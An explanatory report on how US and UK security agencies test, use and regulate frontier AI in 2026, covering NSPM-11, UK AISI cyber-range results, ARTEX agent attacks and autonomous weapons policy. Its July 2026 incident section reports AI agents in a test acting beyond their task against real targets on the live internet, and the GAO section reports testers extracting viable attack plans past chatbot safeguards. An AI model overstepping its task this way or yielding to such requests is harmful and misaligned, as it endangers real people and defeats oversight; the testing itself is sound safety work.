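# National security agencies and frontier AI: engagement, policy instruments and precedents, 2026–2027

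## What frontier AI is and which agencies deal with it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, summarise reports, answer chemistry questions and search a program for security flaws. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For some years they sold them to businesses and the public, and governments were one customer among many. In April 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI began to keep their best hacking models back from general sale and offer them only to vetted security partners, as R&D World reported in *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on testing such models before release, and the memorandum NSPM-11, on their use by defence and intelligence agencies.

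### Models, weights and copies

"Frontier" AI refers to the most capable models at a given time, and a model that leads in spring may be ordinary by winter. American officials have tried to define the category in two ways. In 2023 they used the amount of computing that went into training. Under EO 14409 they use measured ability at cyber operations. A "covered frontier model" is one that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds to be above a classified threshold of that ability, so a model that leads the world in medicine might not qualify.

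A frontier AI developer produces a large file of numbers, called the model weights. The numbers start out more or less random. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the system and adjusts the numbers each time it makes a wrong prediction. After months of this on many thousands of chips, the numbers hold what the model has learned. Training is very expensive, but copying the finished weights costs little. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer, and can train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor how customers use the model and cut off a customer's access. Governments worry that a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, and that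 a company might cut off a military's access to its model.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. R&D World counted new ones from Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek in April 2026 alone. Publication is irreversible, so officials cannot limit a model to trusted organisations once its weights are out. In August 2026 the White House told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its testing programme, according to Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba*, a report on remarks by the NSA's deputy director. R&D World had judged in June that the cheap open-weight models were still below the level of concern, but outsiders cannot check this because the threshold is classified.

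Someone can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining the file. In distillation, they send a strong model many questions and train a second model to imitate its answers. The second model gains part of the first one's skill at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own products. It becomes a security matter when a competitor or a foreign laboratory does it against the owner's wishes. This is hard to detect because each question looks like ordinary use.

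### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

Official American terminology for AI has recently become misleading. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term exactly the same scope that federal law already gave the old one. Both terms cover any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, including email spam filters.

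Outside government, "superintelligence", written as one word, means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) contrasts this meaning with the official one. Giella also found agencies using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on a single page. The State Department, for example, describes its supply-chain initiative Pax Silica as an effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" further down. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

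The order has had little legal effect so far. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that it changes no statute, binds no private party and carries no penalty. Trump's science adviser had until late November 2026 to draft a new statutory definition, which only Congress can enact. In the meantime, a federal page on "SI security" refers to the security of ordinary AI systems, and the term is not evidence that anyone in government has a superhuman machine.

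### User, tester, regulator, owner

A state can deal with a technology in four ways, though people in public debate often use a word like "oversight" for all of them. The quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens when a developer refuses.

| Role of the state | What officials do | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Buy access to a model, or run a copy, for the government's own work | The agency goes without or buys elsewhere |
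| Tester | Measure what a model can do and report the result | No test takes place |
| Regulator | Set binding rules for building, releasing or selling models | The developer breaks the law and faces a penalty |
| Owner | Hold the weights, the computers or the company | There is no separate developer to refuse |

The US government is mainly a user of frontier AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in one half of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, co-written with Horowitz, that the government is among the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. The government does own a good deal of computing, but that is far from owning a frontier model. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is a programme to join the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into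 a platform for AI research.

EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government only a testing role. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's explanation of the order for members of Congress, notes that this leaves a gap, because the government learns nothing from a major developer that declines to take part.

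In practice these roles overlap. A customer the size of the Pentagon can set contract terms that affect a supplier much as a regulation would. Testers also gain power if they help decide who gets a model next, and EO 14409 provides for the government and the developer to jointly select the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model early. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that this lets an intelligence agency help grant privileged access based on a test whose criteria the public cannot see. By July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, which is a regulatory act despite the June order's disclaimers.

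### The American agencies

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. It belongs to the Department of War, and its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. The agency can use a model that finds software flaws both to break into systems and to defend them. In spring 2026 Rudd set up a joint task force to work out how commercial models could run safely on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which drew on reporting by Politico. In August the deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models".

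The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, originally called the AI Security Center, is responsible for the agency's work on protecting AI. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the centre in September 2023 to bring together the agency's scattered AI security efforts, and spoke of keeping foreign actors from stealing American AI. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines the centre's subject as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers poisoned training data, manipulated behaviour and leaked secrets. The centre works with government departments and the companies that build models, and NSPM-11 also tasks it with helping willing companies guard against distillation.

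Since June 2026 the NSA has been both a tester and an eager user of frontier models. Executive Gov listed three forms its access might take: a service that the company hosts, a copy inside a government-controlled environment, or use of a model to probe classified networks. Each would suit a user at least as well as a tester. A practical argument for combining the roles is that few civilian officials know what a dangerous cyber capability looks like. But the combination also means that the NSA judges whether a model is too good at hacking while having its own reasons to want such a model.

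The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources abroad and analyses what they and others report, is much less visible. Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the CIA's director and fourteen other officials, but the memorandum gives the CIA no task by name. Its general instructions to the intelligence community still apply to the CIA, including the one to bring in advanced models from several suppliers quickly. The CIA has an obvious interest in software that sorts and summarises more material than its analysts can read.

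The Director of National Intelligence oversees both agencies in intelligence matters, heads the intelligence community and advises the president. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former chairman of the securities regulator, has held the post since 3 August 2026. NSPM-11 requires the director to make the study of foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis. Clayton's role became much broader on 4 October, when Trump chose him to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal task force* (2026). The other leading members come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper federal role. Intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger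 part in evaluating advanced models before the appointment, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*.

"Department of War" is a secondary name that Trump gave the Department of Defense in September 2025. Under NSPM-11, the department is to get the newest models without delay, from more than one vendor, and on terms that prevent any company from disabling or materially changing a system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. The department also writes the military's rules on autonomy in weapons.

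The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is one of two civilian agencies that matter here. It protects the networks of civilian departments, helps the private operators of power grids, hospitals and banks, and keeps the public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In the transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the subcommittee, said the question for CISA was whether it could turn early access to models into practical guidance and repairs. CISA can issue binding directives to other civilian agencies about their computers but has no such power over AI developers.

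The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the specialist tester. NIST is a standards laboratory with no intelligence mission. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. The agreements with the three companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, also allow tests in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part.

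Several White House offices coordinate this work across agencies. The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy, the science adviser leads on AI policy, the national security adviser represents the defence and intelligence side, and the Office of Management and Budget controls spending and sets rules for how agencies use AI. The NSA director consults the National Cyber Director and the science adviser before declaring a model "covered". EO 14409 also puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where government and industry pool and prioritise the software flaws that AI finds.

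### American policy from 2023 to 2025

The federal government came closest to regulating frontier models in 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require reports from developers. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training run, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests, but it did not have to ask permission. No publicly known model had needed that much computation at the time. Biden's Commerce Department also founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute examine major new models before and after release.

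In October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), ordering defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and limiting how they could use it. It made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, the main channel for voluntary testing of frontier models. The Trump White House later said that the memorandum had burdened adoption with ideological mandates. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, argued in his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz piece that its replacement, NSPM-11, shows more continuity than change. Commanders must still answer for how they use AI, but testing has changed substantially because the defence and intelligence agencies now build their own methods.

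Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report training runs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) argued that the order had imposed needless government control and would stifle innovation. NSM-25 stayed in force for another sixteen months.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. He directed its staff to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to study foreign models. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

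America's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, recommended nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Most of these concerned faster innovation, more data centres and power, and exports of American technology. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier systems for national security risks. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with developers to fit the plan. At the end of 2025 those agreements were still voluntary, and no federal rule required a company to tell the government what a new model could do before releasing it.

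## When an AI capability becomes a national security matter

The US government has not said publicly when a model's abilities become a matter for its intelligence and defence agencies, and the cyber threshold in EO 14409 is classified. Officials' public statements suggest that the practical test is whether a model gives many people an ability that only states or experts used to have, and does so faster than defenders can respond. A model that lets an amateur break into a hospital's network would meet this test unless the hospital could repair its systems first.

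The House Intelligence Committee used this reasoning in a 2026 review of the 9/11 Commission's report, writing that AI could make it "significantly easier for any rogue actor" to carry out more destructive attacks, according to Gizmodo. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, puts more weight on speed. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but leave their goals largely unchanged.

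Companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI's definition covers only what a model can do, while officials also care how many people can use it and how quickly anyone can fix the flaws. A company and a government could therefore agree on a test result and still disagree about a release.

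Hacking is the main case because the race between attackers and software makers is easy to see there. Some software flaws let an outsider take control. The maker can release a fix if it learns of a flaw first, but an attacker who gets there first can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Writing exploits for flaws the maker didn't know about used to take scarce experts weeks or months, so states and professional criminals had most of these exploits.

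### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to a limited group of defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing, as the security company Airbus Protect (2026) describes, and committed more than $100 million to securing critical software. Anthropic chose to restrict the model itself, whereas the administration imposed the June suspension on the company. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, which works only if they repair their software before another developer sells an equally capable model or an attacker obtains one.

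Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed its launch, as the research group Epoch AI noted in a June 2026 review of the public evidence. If GPT-5.5 was as good, Anthropic gave defenders only a short head start. The lack of a catastrophe by June is weak evidence either way, because reported AI-assisted attacks didn't rise sharply until the autumn.

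### AISI's network tests

The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI uses short puzzles, in which a model must break into one target to retrieve hidden text, and "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must complete a long series of steps. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level puzzles. No model could complete puzzles of that difficulty before April 2025.

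The more important result came from The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

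Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, but it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the attempt didn't really test it against the industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower too a month later.

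AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design. The range simulates a company that separates its corporate, management and research systems, protects its internal traffic and runs automated security software on its machines. AISI planted no route through the defences. It gave each model a network connection, no login details and the single goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

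| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
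| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. At those prices, cost will stop very few attackers, and the main obstacle is getting a capable model that won't refuse the task.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system was watching the network and responding. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so AISI treats the result as an attack by someone already inside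 the network. This makes it weak evidence that the models could break in from the internet. Other conditions held the models back. No human steered them, and AISI thinks bigger budgets or better tools might have improved the results.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reached a more limited conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of the simulated network attacks but had no success against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for the AISI result because a range without a security team does little to test evasion. GPT-6 Astra may be far better than its predecessor at getting through a network but hardly better at avoiding detection.

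Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reported that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

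For now, most people who want to use such a model for an attack have to get past the developer's safeguards. OpenAI says that in its tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals are little obstacle in an open-weight model. Haigh, citing AISI, put open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier and expected them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. That date matters most for the "many people" part of the officials' test, and it means defenders may have only months to prepare.

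### The July 2026 incidents

Mathur says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that all of the Zero Energy runs took place with the internet disconnected. AISI had good reason to disconnect it, because AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people and organisations on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026.

AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A single run could include several actions, so these counts do not show how prone each model is to such behaviour. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, quoted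 by the programmer Willison (2026).

AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet to give them the tools a real attacker would have, so they did not need to break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off some of their safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. While trying to solve the puzzle they had been given, the agents acted well beyond its scope.

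AISI ended the tests, published its *Incident Report* in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the case as one of several across the sector. OpenAI, writing about Astra before its release, mentioned another, in which Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was exploited. It did not say who or what was responsible, only that Astra was not involved. Some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products, but that would not easily explain why a government laboratory reported its own mistake.

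These cases fit the officials' test badly. The test is based on who gains a dangerous ability, but in July nobody had meant to attack anyone. The agents' operators had the most reason to expect trouble, yet the activity went on for several days.

### Attacks with AI agents since August 2026

On 5 December 2026 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The hackers use software that American officials call agentic offensive frameworks. An operator sets a goal, and an AI model splits it into steps, runs ordinary hacking tools, reads the results and chooses the next move. It does this against many targets at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the work, according to The Hacker News' *FBI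 Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

The best-known framework is ARTEX, which its developer released in July 2026 as an open-source tool for testing one's own security. Attackers began using it within weeks. The developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

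Microsoft linked ARTEX to a Chinese state-aligned group that tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts after compromising a shared supplier. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after picking a target. The security company CrowdStrike tied the tool to another China-based group, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from financial institutions, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reproduced in RedState's *The FBI Just Issued a Chilling Warning About ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

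Nobody has published a reliable total of AI-assisted attacks. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators, but gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). In Britain, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims who now know what to look for.

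The most serious allegations are still unconfirmed. American officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to breach an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. China denies the allegation. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to be AI-enabled, but his government has not identified the tools.

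Agencies agree much more closely on what has changed. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools did nothing ordinary hackers could not do, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. CISA took the same view, and Swiss, Italian and German agencies also described familiar attacks that move faster and reach further, according to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*.

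In its November alert, the FBI made the stronger claim that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. This is compatible with the NCSC's view, since a technique that is routine for hackers can still be new to everyone else. However, the named campaigns are weak evidence for the FBI's claim, because already skilled groups ran two of the three best-documented ones. So far, the autumn's attacks meet the speed part of the officials' test much more clearly than the part about who gains the ability.

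Official advice has changed accordingly. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reported that the FBI wants organisations to let software revoke stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Haigh told British organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days. Weaknesses in encryption may not be fixable that quickly, because replacing it across banks, governments and the internet takes years. In the first week of December the NSA called discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

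### Terrorist and biological misuse

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether chatbots would help plan an attack, without telling the companies. Investigators chose Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT because they were widely used, and randomly assigned two to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots resisted to some degree, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

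The GAO published the study on 18 November and judged the plans "largely viable". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that outside experts told the GAO the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. The plans also had mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date when the expected event was not taking place. The investigators did not test every instruction, and they filled out the plans with outside sources and their own experience.

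Anthropic objected that the study did not show any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Without that comparison, the study is poor evidence that the four popular products it tested gave anyone a new ability, though it is good evidence that determined users could get past their safeguards. It also cannot rank the chatbots, because it ran only one trial on each. The versions tested were older than the autumn's models. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and reported more refusals and safer answers.

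Members of Congress had already requested something close to the comparison Anthropic wanted. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked the GAO, in a separate letter, how AI had changed what violent extremists could do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more cautious than most of the public debate and argues that AI will also strengthen the states that hunt terrorists, often with a loss of privacy.

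Biological weapons worry officials for the same reasons as hacking, but defenders would need much longer to respond, because a software company can send out a repair in hours, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in December 2026 that her agency was tracking the "emerging" risk that rogue actors would use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, but she cited no case. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and a chatbot can at most give advice about these. The risk is also harder to measure than the risk of hacking. AISI can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can safely test a biological weapon from start to finish.

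## Intelligence and defence agencies as users of frontier AI

American defence and intelligence agencies worry about what others might do with the most capable models, and they also want those models for their own work. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is their main instruction on how to obtain and use the models.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House built the memorandum on four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means quick access to new models, and agencies must also remove unnecessary barriers and look for work that AI could improve. Under adaptation, agencies should normally start with commercial or open-source products, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules those out.

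The assurance pillar requires agencies to test the AI systems they buy and make sure that no supplier can disable them. The second requirement is widely read as a response to the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. The accountability pillar makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use and forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

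The assurance pillar calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change, even outside those it was built for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct what a system does. An agency that uses a model to translate intercepted messages needs steerability so that the model translates faithfully, and controllability so that staff notice and step in when it doesn't.

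These definitions do not set a minimum standard. In AISI's July tests, AI agents acted outside their task for days before anyone stopped them, so even a specialist laboratory can fail to keep AI agents under control.

Most of the practical work has a deadline of 90 or 120 days. These are the main tasks:

| Due in 2026 | Task | Who leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
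| 3 September | Issue a classified annex on sensitive matters | Not specified |
| 3 September | Set rules for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, Office of Management and Budget |
| 3 September | Plan secure computing, including an AI test range | Science adviser, Office of Management and Budget |
| 3 October | Speed up buying of advanced models from several suppliers | Secretary of War, intelligence agencies |
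| 3 October | Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October | Create a training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | NSA director, Director of National Intelligence |

The expert reserve is meant to give agencies experts outside government to call on when their own staff don't know enough to handle a problem. The personnel office only had to "initiate efforts" towards the reserve by October, so it could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone.

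The Pentagon appears to have missed the deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed it, and the department does not seem to have published a new version by early December. The other tasks are harder to track because outsiders cannot read a classified annex and most of the remaining work ends in internal papers. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to announce when a task is finished, so public silence is weak evidence that the agencies are late.

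The Pentagon introduced rules on AI-written software on 8 September. Its programmers must treat such code as unverified, and a person must approve any change AI makes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. MeriTalk did not link the rules to NSPM-11.

### Directive 3000.09

An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The Pentagon has had a policy on such weapons since November 2012, when its deputy secretary, Ash Carter, signed Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

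The directive is less strict than public debate often assumes. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before a revision in 2023, notes that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in it. Any part of the department that wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said that it prohibited no particular weapon. Commanders still had to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

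In June 2026 a Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This may be true of the department's practice, but it overstates what the directive requires.

The directive also covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a language model that reads intelligence reports and suggests what to bomb, as long as a person then decides to fire. The military's guidance on choosing targets matters more for such systems, and the Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter in the guidance predicts a move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed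 of war and rivals' progress may require complete autonomy, and warns that this raises serious moral and legal problems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, which is consistent with the chapter because the chapter describes future systems.

The department has meanwhile kept building autonomous forces. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a path to establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a memo published on 3 December calls for choosing a nominee to lead the command by early January. The Pentagon may therefore choose a nominee before it publishes the new rules for autonomous weapons.

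### Models on classified networks

Secret material stays on networks with no connection to the public internet, so a model is of limited use to an intelligence agency until a copy runs inside such a network. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on these networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* called the step historic but did not name the companies or give any terms.

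OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two resemble the limits Anthropic had wanted. How much the terms restrict the military depends on their wording, such as whether suggesting a target counts as directing a weapon.

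The NSA wants an even wider choice of models. Its deputy director, Kosiba, asked for all of them in August. ExecutiveGov (2026) noted that he did not identify the ones the agency already used or say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. He also said that a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output for compliance with the law. That promise will become harder to keep as the agency uses more AI.

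### Maven in the Iran war

The best-documented military use of these models is in the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets and plan strikes. The US military has used it in targeting since at least 2019, when it supported the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The military began using chatbots later, and the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that it had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

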